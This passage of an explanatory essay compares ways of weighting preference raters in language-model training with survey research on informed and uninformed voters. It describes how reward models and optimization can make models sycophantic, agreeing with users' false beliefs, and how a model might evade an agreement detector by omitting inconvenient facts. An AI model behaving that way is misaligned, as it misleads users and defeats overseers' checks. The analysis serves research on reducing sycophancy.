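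The algorithm also assumes that each comparison has one true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) therefore describes it as well suited to cases where raters disagree because some are mistaken, but poorly suited to cases where the developer wants to learn the disagreement itself. On matters of taste, the algorithm would rate people with more common preferences as more reliable.

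### When most raters share the bias

Independence matters even more here than for choosing the weights, because shared errors also distort the estimates of competence. For example, five raters might each judge 100 comparisons. The user states a false belief in 50 of them and a true belief in the other 50, so the answer that agrees with the user is correct only in the second 50. Three raters always choose the answer that agrees with the user, and the other two always choose the correct answer. The developer shows the two answers in random order and records whether each rater chose the first or the second.

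All five raters are right on the true beliefs. On the false beliefs, three choose the agreeable answer and two choose the correct one. If the developer measures competence by agreement with the majority, the three score 100% and the two score 50%, although their real accuracies are the reverse. Log-odds weights then give the two correct raters no influence.

Dawid and Skene's algorithm starts less abruptly but soon reaches the same result.

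| Cycle | Chance that the agreeable answer is correct when the belief is false | Estimated accuracy of the three | Estimated accuracy of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 92% | 96% | 54% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 100% | 50% |
| Actual values | 0% | 50% | 100% |

In the first cycle, the three raters who favor the agreeable answer get a slightly higher estimated accuracy because more raters agree with them. Their votes then count for more, which makes the agreeable answer look more likely to be correct and raises their estimated accuracy again. With equal weights, the false-belief comparisons would have given the agreeable answer a reward advantage of about 0.4. With the estimated weights, the two dissenters' votes no longer count, so the same comparisons look unanimous. If only two of the five raters had favored the agreeable answer, the algorithm would have discarded their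 votes instead and removed the bias completely.

More data of the same kind would not help, because a million comparisons in the same proportions would produce the same table. Better estimates of competence would not fully solve the problem either. Even when Kohli gave accuracy-weighted voting and Dawid and Skene's method the correct answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panels and independent ones.

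Mulligan proposes a very similar procedure for elections, taken from Baharad and colleagues, who call it Q. It needs only the record of how each citizen voted in the past. An election authority gives every voter a provisional competence, uses these to calculate how likely each past choice was to be correct, re-estimates the competences, and repeats the process until the estimates stop changing. In Mulligan's view, Q improves on an examination because it requires no effort from voters, updates itself after each election, and doesn't require anyone to decide which policies were right. However, the authority has to know how everyone voted.

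He illustrates it with seven simulated voters of varying competence and eleven elections. Simple majority voting chooses correctly in six of the eleven. Q's estimates of competence range from 0.18 to 0.99, reasonably close to the true values of 0.25 to 0.90, and voting with the resulting weights gets all eleven right. Three of the seven voters end up with negative weights, so their votes for a candidate help the opponent. Mill, by contrast, wanted every qualified voter to have at least one vote.

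Mulligan considers the objection that an early mistake could compound, as it did with the five raters. He replies that nobody is always right or always wrong, and that Q needs only the weak assumption that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong. But the five raters satisfy this assumption, since they are always right when they all agree. The estimates fail because three of the raters make the same mistake on the same comparisons, whereas Mulligan's simulated voters err independently. Elsewhere in the essay he rejects the miracle of aggregation because, he says, voters' errors are systematic. If he is right about that, Q would often reward voters for sharing the most popular error. He acknowledges that he has no idea whether his scheme would improve real political decisions.

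### Gold questions as a measure of competence

Gold questions score raters against known answers instead of the majority, but they help with the five raters only if some of the questions involve a user with a false belief. If the user is right in every gold question, all five raters score 100% and get equal weights, so the agreeable answer still wins three to two. If the user is wrong in half of them, as in the real work, the three raters who prefer the agreeable answer score 50% and get zero weight, so the other two decide.

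A few such questions may not be enough. Suppose the two correct raters score 95%, which gives them a combined weight of 5.89. If one gold question in ten tests a false belief, the other three raters score 90% and have a combined weight of 6.59, so they still outvote the correct two. False-belief questions have to make up more than about 12% of the test before the weights favor the correct answer. A developer can avoid this problem by scoring these questions separately, since the three raters get none of them right.

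Short tests also give unstable weights. A rater who gets 18 of 20 questions right has a weight of 2.20, and getting 19 right raises it to 2.94. A perfect score gives an infinite weight, which would let one person overrule everybody else. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary mistake to every record, which changes the three weights to 1.85, 2.30 and 3.04.

A developer can also combine gold questions with Dawid and Skene's algorithm. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for models that process sound and video, held the answers to its gold questions fixed throughout the calculation and used each annotator's errors on those questions as the starting estimate. The in-house experts had no such record, so *VGGSounder* added 50 imaginary judgments in their favor, which gave them a high weight from the first cycle. This is sensible if the experts are better, but it would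 entrench any bias they share, because the calculation begins by assuming that they are right.

Somebody still has to decide what to test. Mulligan rejects voting examinations partly for this reason. He asks whether knowing how a bill becomes law makes anyone a better judge of policy, and how to grade an expert in economics who can't find Iraq on a map. Gold questions are easier to defend because they can have the same form as the rating task. But the developer has to suspect a bias before writing questions that would reveal it, and if the people who write the answers share the bias, raters who also share it will score higher.

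Raters could also judge their own competence. Bradley and Thompson (2011), in *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule*, propose giving each member of a group ten votes for ten questions and letting them put several votes on the questions they know best. Everyone has the same total influence, but each question gets more votes from the people who are good at it. They find that this performs nearly as well as rule by the experts if people care only about the truth and know their own strengths. The method could work for raters who know they are weak at a subject such as chemistry. But raters have no reason to hold back their votes if they don't realize that a belief is false, or if they prefer agreement out of kindness.

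### Correcting a bias instead of discounting the rater

A biased rater may be very useful if their errors are predictable, even though weighting treats such a rater as less valuable. This is the central point of *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang, 2010), a paper on workers who do small paid tasks online. The paper distinguishes bias, which an employer can remove by correcting the worker's answers, from true error, which is unrecoverable. Earlier methods misjudged workers' quality because they did not separate the two. The paper's algorithm does, and it scores each worker on the error that remains after correction.

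When raters give scores, subtraction can correct a known bias, but it can't help with a rater who scores at random. In the earlier case, 60 less competent raters had no bias and 40 more competent ones scored flattering answers 10 points too high, so the full pool was only as accurate as 20 unbiased raters. Dropping the 40 biased raters would leave 60 unbiased ones. If the developer knows the size of the bias and instead subtracts 10 points from each of the biased raters' scores, the pool becomes as accurate as 100 unbiased raters.

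When raters choose between two answers, the developer can give a rater's two possible votes different weights. For example, a rater might pick the answer that agrees with the user 99% of the time when it is correct and 90% of the time when it is wrong. If the two situations are equally common, this rater is right about 55% of the time, so log-odds weighting gives each of their votes a weight of only 0.18. But they are ten times as likely to vote against the agreeable answer when it is wrong as when it is correct, so a vote against it should get a weight of 2.30. A vote for it should get about 0.10.

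A confusion matrix can represent this difference only if the developer records the judgments in a way that reveals it. With the five raters, the data showed only whether a rater chose the first or the second answer, and because the order was random, the preference for agreement was invisible. Suppose the developer instead records whether each chosen answer agrees with the user, and runs Dawid and Skene's algorithm again. The three biased raters now report "agrees" in all 100 comparisons. Their votes are equally likely whichever answer is correct, so they have no effect in step 4, and the two correct raters determine the result. The chance that the agreeable answer is correct when the belief is false starts at 60% as before, but now falls to 36%, 13% and 2% in the following cycles, and then practically to zero.

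The same votes lead to opposite conclusions, and the developer reached the right one without any gold questions. This required comparisons in which the user was right as well as ones in which the user was wrong, and the developer had to suspect in advance that agreement was the relevant feature. If the two remaining raters had shared a habit of contradicting users on certain subjects, the algorithm would have treated that habit as the truth, because it can detect only that their votes vary together.

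## How training enlarges the bias that remains

A trained model can be far more biased than the raters whose labels trained it. Weighting affects how strongly the labels favor agreeing with a mistaken user, and training then determines how far the model moves in that direction. Shapira and colleagues analyze how raters' choices shape the reward and how the reward changes the model's behaviour.

### From the reward to the trained model

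Training with a reward and a Kullback–Leibler penalty has an exact ideal solution, which real training approximates. It gives each answer the probability

new probability = old probability × e^(s × r) / mean(e^(s × r))

where r is the answer's reward and the mean is over the starting model's answers. The optimization strength, s, is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. A reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by about 2.7 at strength 1, and by about 148 at strength 5.

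Training therefore reweights answers much as a developer reweights raters, and the algebra is the same. Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The model's rate of agreement changes by

change = Cov(g, e^(s × r)) / mean(e^(s × r))

where the covariance is again over the starting model's answers. Sycophancy rises exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a higher average e^(s × r) than corrections. The result holds at any strength and for any other behaviour that the developer can measure in an answer, such as length or rudeness.

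The change also depends on how much the starting model varies between agreeing with the user and correcting them. If it always corrects the user, training has no agreeing answers to favor, so the rate of agreement stays at zero whatever the reward.

At low strength, only the average rewards matter, and sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have the higher average. At high strength, the few answers with the highest rewards matter most, so sycophancy can fall instead. Suppose, as in a counterexample by Shapira and colleagues, that every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually good, have a reward of 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.3. A model that starts at 30% agreement rises to 34% at strength 0.5 but falls to 7% at strength 2, where the unusually good corrections make up most of its answers.

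### From the raters' choices to the reward

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs, can create a reward gap between the two. Their mixed-pair statistic is the average, over these pairs, of the log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing answer. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, this statistic equals the gap in average reward. At low strength, sycophancy therefore rises if the statistic is positive and falls if it is negative.

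Raters can prefer agreeing answers in most comparisons while the average log-odds is negative, because a few answers that almost always lose pull the average down sharply. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are polite and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is grovelling and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so weak optimization makes the model slightly less sycophantic.

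The exception is narrow in this example, because the direction reverses at a strength of only about 0.1. At strength 5, training raises a model's agreement from 30% to 75% by removing the grovelling answers and keeping the polite ones.

Real preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is still positive if the mixed-pair statistic exceeds a margin, which grows with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. If all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the margin is 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22. If raters choose agreement with 60% probability on every mixed pair, the statistic is 0.41, which exceeds the margin. At 54%, the statistic is only 0.16, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a positive reward gap.

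Pooling raters of different reliability can cause such errors, even if each rater fits the model. Suppose careful raters prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that they prefer A to C 94% of the time. With 60 random raters for every 40 careful ones, the pooled shares fall to 62% for A over B, 62% for B over C and 68% for A over C. Under the model, however, the two 62% shares imply 73% for A over C.

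### Dropping the random raters

In a hypothetical pool of 100 raters, 60 choose at random and 40 careful raters each choose the agreeing answer over the correction 60% of the time. For simplicity, all agreeing answers have one reward and all corrections another. The agreeing answer gets 54% of the pooled choices, which makes the reward gap 0.16. A competence filter that drops the random raters raises the share to 60% and the gap to 0.41.

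The starting model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time. The table shows how often it agrees after training.

| Optimization strength | Labels from all 100 raters | Labels from the 40 careful raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 33% | 39% |
| 2 | 37% | 49% |
| 5 | 49% | 76% |
| 10 | 68% | 96% |

Within each column, the labels stay the same and only the optimization strength changes, so the increase down the column is amplification by optimization. Even the slight lean in the pooled labels eventually produces a model that usually agrees. The difference between the columns is amplification by weighting. The careful raters shared a bias that the random choices had diluted, and filtering out those choices restored it to full strength without making any rater more biased.

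The pooled share isn't enough to predict whether a filter will do this. In an earlier example the agreeing answer also got 54% of the choices, but 70% of the 60 less competent raters chose it, compared with 30% of the 40 more competent ones. At strength 5, the same filter would reduce that model's agreement from 49% to less than 1%. Optimization magnifies both the benefit of a filter that removes a bias and the harm of one that strengthens it.

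Random raters dilute the reward for quality as well as the reward for agreement. If the careful raters prefer the clearer of two answers 80% of the time, dropping the random raters multiplies the reward for clarity by 2.8 and the reward for agreement by 2.5. Much of the extra sycophancy at a given strength therefore comes from optimizing more strongly for everything the careful raters like.

A developer can undo this part by rescaling the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the weight of the Kullback–Leibler penalty by that constant. In the table, the filtered labels at strength 2 give the same 49% as the pooled labels at strength 5. Lowering the strength for the filtered labels to about 1.8 gives clarity the same influence as it has with the pooled labels at strength 5.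 The model then agrees 47% of the time, which is slightly better than without the filter.

Some training methods rescale rewards automatically. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the developer subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If three answers in ten agree with the user and nothing else affects the reward, those three score +1.53 and the seven that correct the user score −0.65. These scores are the same whether raters favored agreement 54% or 60% of the time, so diluting the bias without reversing it does not reduce its effect here.

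It offers none in best-of-N selection either, where the developer leaves the model unchanged, samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model used to select answers only has to rank them correctly, so the size of the gaps between their rewards doesn't matter. With four samples from the model that agrees 30% of the time, the chance that at least one agrees with the user is 76%, and an agreeing answer is then selected under either set of labels.

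Rescaling cannot undo all the effects of noise, because noise in limited data makes a reward model rank some answers wrongly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that randomizing half the labels lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 75.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better answer. The models kept most of their ranking ability, but the loss gives a developer with little data some reason to drop raters who label at random, even if the remaining raters share a bias.

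### Measured reward gaps

Shapira and colleagues tested whether existing reward models favor answers that agree with the user. They used factual questions in which the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to correct any mistake. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

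Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so weak optimization should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

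The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. The two sets of instructions changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or for how encouraging the answers sounded. The reward models were also much smaller than those developers often use.

Shapira and colleagues used a best-of-N test to check whether these gaps predict behaviour. They divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average reward. A different language model then generated N answers to each prompt without special instructions, and the researchers selected the one the reward model scored highest. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the link between reward and behaviour. The link between raters and reward rests on the theorems, because the experiments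 used finished reward models and did not examine the raters behind them.

The bias can also build up during training. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, an AI judge graded answers for GRPO training in place of human raters. The researchers had an AI model write pairs of grading instructions, one emphasizing a value such as supportiveness and the other its opposite, and trained a separate model with each. After 10 training steps, the models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained to show its opposite. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to reward agreement, so the experiment doesn't show how common such a bias in the reward is. Values picked at random gave differences in both directions.

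Sycophancy can also come from sources that no weighting of raters would affect. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Every model tested before post-training deferred to claims in the prompt, but these models mostly kept a correct answer when the user merely objected to it. Models began to give in to such objections at the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example answers. Preference training then made giving in less common in the Tülu 3 models and more common in the OLMo 2 models.

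Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the labels don't favor agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a version of OLMo 3 that abandoned correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. The chosen answers in its training data agreed with the user about as often as the rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

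Most of the increase came from pairs in which a large model had written the chosen answer and a small model the rejected one. The large model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one, and the trained model learned this difference from answers that seldom involved any pressure. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping their chosen and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%. Sycophancy did not fall when the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible for it were removed from the full dataset.

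No human raters chose between the answers in those pairs, so the experiment doesn't test competence weighting. But competent raters would probably prefer the large model's better answers more consistently than careless raters would, so giving competent raters more weight could strengthen the effect.

### Penalizing agreement directly

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward itself. The developer subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief and leaves all other rewards alone. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a prompt is

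λ = (1/s) × ln(mean of e^(s × r) for agreeing answers / mean of e^(s × r) for corrections)

or zero if this is negative. Of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In the example with 60 random raters, the penalty equals the reward gap, which is 0.16 with the pooled labels and 0.41 with the filtered ones. With either set of labels, the model stays at 30% agreement at every strength, so the developer can drop the random raters to get a stronger signal about clarity without making the model more sycophantic.

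The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a model that starts out sycophantic stays that way. Calculating it separately for every prompt would also take a lot of computation. Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which holds the average rate steady but allows sycophancy to rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

A bigger difficulty is that the developer needs a reliable detector of agreement. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, or the penalty will fall on answers that rightly agree with the user. If the detector consistently misses one kind of agreeing answer, training makes that kind more common. Suppose it misses answers that agree only by leaving out inconvenient facts, and that these make up a fifth of the starting model's agreeing answers. With the filtered labels, a penalty of 0.41 and a strength of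 5, the model ends up agreeing 50% of the time instead of 30%, and about two-thirds of its agreeing answers are ones the detector misses.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a penalty of this type in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. Their detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations. They asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems and varied whether the user claimed to like or dislike each poem. As the number of sampled answers per prompt rose to 32, selecting the answer with the highest ordinary reward made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, while selecting by the penalized reward made it depend less. This is encouraging, but they caution that probes can be brittle, and selecting among samples doesn't train the model, so it had no chance to learn new ways around the detector.

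Penalizing one fault can also push the model towards another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized long answers during GRPO training, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the model's accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Penalizing agreement might similarly make a model contradict users needlessly. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scoring the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out such side effects, so the developer has to test the answers the model gives after training.

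## What surveys show about informed and uninformed voters

Finding out whether less competent people are more biased than others requires data. Political scientists have studied the equivalent question about voters for decades, using surveys that test political knowledge and ask for opinions.

### The enlightened preferences method

Some voters know far more about politics than others. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (Althaus, 2003) reports the answers to 18 factual questions from the 1992 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey. The best-informed quarter of respondents averaged 15.6 correct answers, and the least-informed quarter averaged 2.5. Only 13% of the bottom quarter could name the more conservative of the two main parties. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so many presumably didn't guess.

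Comparing the two quarters' opinions directly would be misleading. Informed people also tend to be richer and better educated, and might want different policies for those reasons. Researchers therefore estimate "enlightened preferences", the opinions that the same population would hold if everyone knew a great deal about politics. Caplan describes the steps in a post on his blog Bet On It, *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*:

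1. A survey tests political knowledge, asks about policies or candidates, and records traits such as income, sex and race.
2. The researcher fits a model that predicts each opinion from knowledge and traits. Knowledge can have a different effect in each group, for example making rich people keener on free markets and poor people less keen.
3. The researcher sets everyone's knowledge to the maximum, leaves their other traits alone, and averages the predicted opinions.

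A typical model is

P(support) = F(a + b·x + k × (c + d·x))

where x stands for a person's traits, k for knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and F for a function that turns any number into a probability. Enlightened preferences are the average prediction with k = 1 for everybody.

The method measures something narrower than its name suggests. In the chapter *The Impact of Information Effects*, Althaus quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who defines people's interests as what they would prefer with perfect information, including the experience of having lived with the results of each choice. A perfect quiz score reflects much less knowledge than that. The method also extrapolates, since few real voters come close to a perfect score. Even in the best-informed quarter, only 27% knew that William Rehnquist was Chief Justice.

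### Estimates for American voters

In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels used the method to test the miracle of aggregation in the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He measured knowledge by the interviewer's rating of how well informed each respondent seemed. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost 2 points better.

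Some of the difference between individuals' actual and informed votes looks like noise. Bartels later wrote, in *How smart is the American voter?*, that actual choices fell about halfway between fully informed choices and coin tosses. On that estimate, a group that would give a candidate 70% of its votes if fully informed gives 60%, and a group that would give 30% gives 40%. If the groups are equally large, the candidate gets 50% whether or not the voters are fully informed.

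The five presidents who ran for re-election in this period averaged about 52% of the two-party vote, but on Bartels's estimate fully informed voters would have given them about 47%. Random voting by less informed voters could have raised that 47% towards 50% but not past it, so it can't explain the incumbents' advantage. If the informed voters judged the presidents correctly, the advantage is evidence of a bias concentrated among less informed voters.

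In 1998 Althaus applied the method to policy, simulating fully informed answers to more than forty questions from the 1988 and 1992 surveys. Compared with those answers, the public was too conservative on some issues and too progressive on others. Caplan summarizes the wider literature as finding that enlightened preferences are generally more socially liberal and more economically conservative than actual opinion. He admits that this result suits his own libertarian views.

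These gaps also fit the concentrated condition, with the same proviso about informed opinion. But they run in different directions on different issues, so we can't predict from one issue which way uninformed voters will lean on another. Althaus adds that surveys can overrepresent some groups' views because political knowledge is unevenly distributed. A poll may therefore misrepresent the public even if no respondent has been misled.

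### A competence filter with balanced groups

The calculation is nearly the same as dropping uninformed voters and then restoring each demographic group to its original size. Suppose 500 richer and 500 poorer voters give their opinions on a tax cut.

| Voters | Number | Support for the tax cut |
|---|---|---|
| Richer, informed | 300 | 70% |
| Richer, uninformed | 200 | 60% |
| Poorer, informed | 100 | 40% |
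| Poorer, uninformed | 400 | 50% |

Overall support for the cut is 57%. A plain competence filter, which keeps only the 400 informed voters, raises it to 62.5%, mainly because three-quarters of them are richer. The enlightened preferences method uses the same measure of competence but lowers the figure to 55%, because it predicts that 70% of all richer voters and 40% of all poorer voters would support the cut if informed. Giving each uninformed voter a weight of 0, each informed richer voter a weight of 1.67 and each informed poorer voter a weight of 5 produces the same 55%.

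The covariance between weight and opinion explains the difference. It has two parts, because weights vary both between groups and within them. The change in the groups' shares accounts for 4.5 points of the plain filter's 5.5-point shift. Balanced weights give each group the same average weight, which removes the between-group part and leaves only the effect of differences within groups.

The weights that balance the sample reduce its precision, giving the 1,000 responses an effective sample size of 300 by Kish's formula. Real models also include about twenty traits, such as religion, region and union membership, and many combinations of these traits contain hardly any informed people. Estimates for those combinations come from the fitted curve, so the results for poorly informed groups depend heavily on its shape.

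The calculation doesn't check whether the informed voters are right. Suppose informed people in both groups have read the same mistaken forecast, which raises their support for the tax cut by 10 points. The method still gives 55%, although the figure without the mistake would be 45%. It would also treat uninformed voters who never saw the forecast as the ones in error.

Caplan concedes a version of this. He thinks the results indicate that democracies adopt bad policies given the values people already hold, but don't show whether the policies are bad in a more objective sense. He also notes that many economists in the 1930s supported New Deal policies that modern economists regard as deeply misguided, though he thinks the average economist of the time was probably still more critical of them than the public was. If so, giving economists more weight would have reduced the error but left much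 of it in place.

### Whether the knowledge causes the difference

If the recorded traits don't explain a difference between informed and uninformed people, the model treats it as an effect of knowledge. Caplan's example of how this can go wrong is that people who know a lot about reptiles buy more of them, probably because they liked reptiles first. He expects less of this reverse causation in politics, since few people study international trade for fun.

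Re-estimates for the five elections from 1992 to 2008 give more reason for caution. The number of adults in a household should have little to do with anyone's vote, but using it in place of political knowledge also improved the model's fit, and the improvement was statistically significant in three of the five elections. In nine of twelve cases, changing people's scores for authoritarianism and egalitarianism instead of their knowledge gave predictions whose margins of error overlapped with those of the "fully informed" predictions. Some of the apparent effect of information may therefore come from the values of the people who acquire it.

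Researchers can avoid this problem by informing people and asking them again. In deliberative polling, a sample of the public studies an issue, discusses it in groups and questions experts. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) compared this approach with the statistical one on the same respondents. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects opinion across a range of prominent issues. The effect is therefore unlikely to be purely an artefact of the statistical model, although group discussion can change minds for reasons unrelated to information.

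In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens told randomly chosen respondents a single fact, such as that the crime rate had been falling or that foreign aid took up less than one cent of every dollar the American government spent. These facts changed opinions about building prisons and cutting aid. Because he chose who received them at random, values or personality can't explain the difference. Other experimenters, including Kuklinski and colleagues in 2000, have found much less change from giving people correct facts, so his result may not hold for every issue.

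The facts had the largest effect on respondents who already scored highest for general political knowledge. Gilens suggests that general knowledge helps people use new information. His result also means that many of these respondents would have held different views on prisons or aid had they known one relevant fact. Because high scorers also lacked these facts, setting everyone's general knowledge to the maximum would have left the resulting bias in the estimate.

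### Enlightened preference voting

The philosopher Jason Brennan wants to use the method to decide elections. Under his proposal, enlightened preference voting, every citizen votes, provides demographic information and takes a test of basic political knowledge. The government then estimates what the public would have chosen if its demographics were the same but everyone had scored perfectly on the test, and that choice wins. Gibbons (2022) discusses the proposal in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* as "rule by simulated oracle". It is a form of epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more.

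Brennan begins by arguing that a single vote almost never decides an election, so voters gain little from studying the issues or questioning their own biases, and the result affects everybody. He wants to correct for this while keeping the other features of liberal representative government.

Unlike Mill's extra votes, the proposal gives no class more influence than its numbers warrant. In the tax example, poorer voters make up half of the simulated electorate, although they are only a quarter of the informed. Nobody loses the right to vote. An uninformed citizen's income, race and region still count in the calculation, but their opinion hardly does. In effect, the 100 informed poorer voters speak for the 400 uninformed ones.

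Brennan has also suggested letting randomly selected citizens decide what the test covers, which would make it harder for politicians to write it to suit themselves. The test would still miss facts that those citizens would never think to ask about, and the proposal improves decisions only where informed voters are closer to the truth than less informed voters of the same background.

### Partisan reasoning among informed voters

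Several critics of epistocracy, among them Michael Hannon and Paul Gunn, argue that informed people tend to be more partisan, and that partisans defend their side. They rely on experiments by Milton Lodge and Charles Taber, which Gibbons reports. Participants who knew more about politics were more inclined to seek out arguments for their existing view, spent more time and energy attacking arguments against it, and moved further towards the extremes.

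Partisans can be badly wrong even about facts on the public record. Bartels, quoted in The American Prospect, describes a 1988 survey in which most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under President Reagan, when it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. In 1996, most Republicans said the budget deficit had grown under President Clinton, when it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. Bartels adds that such mistakes are often most common among people who are generally well informed about politics.

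Gibbons thinks the critics read too much into the experiments. Lodge and Taber tested knowledge with 17 general questions and counted everyone in the top half as sophisticated. An Italian study of the same kind used three questions, including one about the number of deputies in the lower house. People who pass such tests may know little about economics or government, and some evidence suggests that the very best informed resist partisan influence better than others. This reply weakens the objection, but Gibbons concedes that nobody has shown real experts to be more rational.

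He also questions whether knowledge makes people partisan. Committed partisans follow politics more closely and learn more as a result, so commitment could cause both the knowledge and the bias. Taber and Lodge attribute the smaller bias of uninformed participants to a lack of motivation and ability to defend their attitudes. They found no sign of principled moderation among these participants, whose opinions were about as extreme as those of the most knowledgeable. On some issues, the difference in biased reasoning between the two groups disappeared.

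If the people who pass a competence test are more biased, filtering by that test selects for bias whether or not knowledge caused it. Gibbons accepts this, but argues that if knowledge doesn't cause bias, a better test could find people who are both knowledgeable and fair-minded. For the simulated oracle, he proposes setting everyone's rationality, as well as their knowledge, to a high level. The survey would then need to measure rationality, for example by testing whether people change their minds when the evidence goes against them or can state an opponent's case fairly. Gibbons thinks such tests would be too expensive for an entire electorate, but a simulation would need only a sample.

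The dispute also affects how to read Bartels's result about incumbents. Hannon points out that less informed voters are more likely to reward a president for a strong economy, while better-informed voters tend to ignore it. If rewarding good performance is sensible, part of the incumbents' 5 points may reflect an error by informed voters, and the simulation would remove a reasonable judgment. Gibbons replies that voters who reward presidents this way often look only at the recent past and neglect the rest of the term. The survey alone can't show which group is mistaken.

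Partisan bias also affects an average less than it affects individuals. Suppose that 55% of voters favor one party and 45% the other, and that partisanship shifts uninformed voters' estimates of a policy's benefits by 4 points towards their own side and informed voters' estimates by 10. The opposing biases partly cancel, leaving an average bias of 0.4 points among the uninformed and 1 point among the informed. An informed electorate would disagree more, but its average estimate would be only slightly further from the truth. Gibbons makes a related point about scientists, whose dogmatic loyalty to rival theories can stop their field from abandoning a good theory too soon.

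The evidence on partisanship thus suggests that competent people are as biased as others, or more so, in their individual reasoning. It is weaker evidence that informed voters would make worse decisions as a group, because their errors would have to lean mostly the same way.

### Motivated numeracy

Gibbons warns that testing reasoning ability directly to find fair-minded voters could instead select less fair-minded ones, because Dan Kahan's research suggests that people who reason well may use the skill to protect their political identity. The best-known evidence is an experiment with 1,111 American adults by Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017).

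Participants judged what a small table of results implied. In one version, the table showed results from a trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The improvement rate was therefore lower among users (75%) than among non-users (84%), even though more users improved in total. Most participants got the problem wrong, but those who scored high on a test of numerical skill did better.

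Other participants saw the same numbers presented as increases or decreases in crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The correct answer now fit one political side's views and contradicted the other's. Highly numerate participants were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it fit their politics than when it contradicted them. Among less numerate participants, the difference was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people put more effort into the calculation when the obvious answer was unwelcome.

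Most later attempts to replicate the result have failed. *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (Persson et al., 2021) did not reproduce the larger gap among numerate people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) used a large probability sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Their result deserves more weight than the original, whose central claim rests on comparing small subgroups.

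If the original finding had held up, selecting voters for numeracy would have favored individuals with more partisan bias. The replications instead support the view that numerate and less numerate people are about equally biased. If so, selecting for numeracy would produce a group of voters who are better at arithmetic but do little to reduce partisan bias.

### Biases that the survey doesn't measure

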